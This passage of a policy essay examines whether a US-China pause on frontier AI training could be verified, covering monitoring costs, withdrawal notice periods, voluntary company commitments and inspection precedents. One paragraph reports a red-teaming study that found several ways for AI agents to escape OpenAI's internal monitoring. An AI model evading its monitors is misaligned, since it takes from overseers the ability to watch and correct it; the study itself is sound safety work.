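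The model also sets a low standard for monitoring. At the minimum level needed to make cheating a bad bet on these payoffs, 68% of cheaters would still succeed, which would hardly reassure a government that feared for its survival. By Gan's formula, cutting that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

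### Whether Beijing could believe Washington

Chinese officials would have good reason to worry that an American halt would not last. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, though it did so openly, which gave other countries a chance to respond. Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. By Gan's figures, this notice period would be too short for a rival that needed almost seven months.

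Promises by American companies are even weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It delayed its next model that autumn, but could have reversed that decision at any time. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary.

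The American government may also not know enough about American AI developers to vouch for them. For METR's report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that, when their test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. If a company can miss what is happening on its own computers, an American promise that no forbidden training is taking place would need independent checks.

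But Chinese officials can read METR's report, while American officials have no comparable account of a Chinese developer. An American company would struggle to hide a large programme for 17 years, because employees can safely speak to journalists and courts. Journalists, courts and employees would be less likely to expose a classified military project. The United States built the first atomic bomb in secret, and if a halt covered only commercial developers, Chinese officials would wonder whether the Pentagon was still developing frontier AI.

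China's government would probably find it easier than America's to let inspectors in, if it wanted to. It could order every company to open its data centres and records. American companies could challenge such an order in court, and the American government has been reluctant to accept searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. But when Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. No country has yet demanded such an inspection.

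Washington would need more proof of a halt than Beijing would, because Washington has fewer other ways to learn what its rival's developers are doing. The guardrails that the two governments agreed in May 2026 do not limit training, so neither has had to prove that it stopped. They could start by testing verification at one data centre in each country, where the other's engineers would try to tell from power use, network traffic and records whether the chips were training a model. The Natural Resources Defense Council's seismologists began on a similar scale, with three stations and a first-year budget of $2.4 million.
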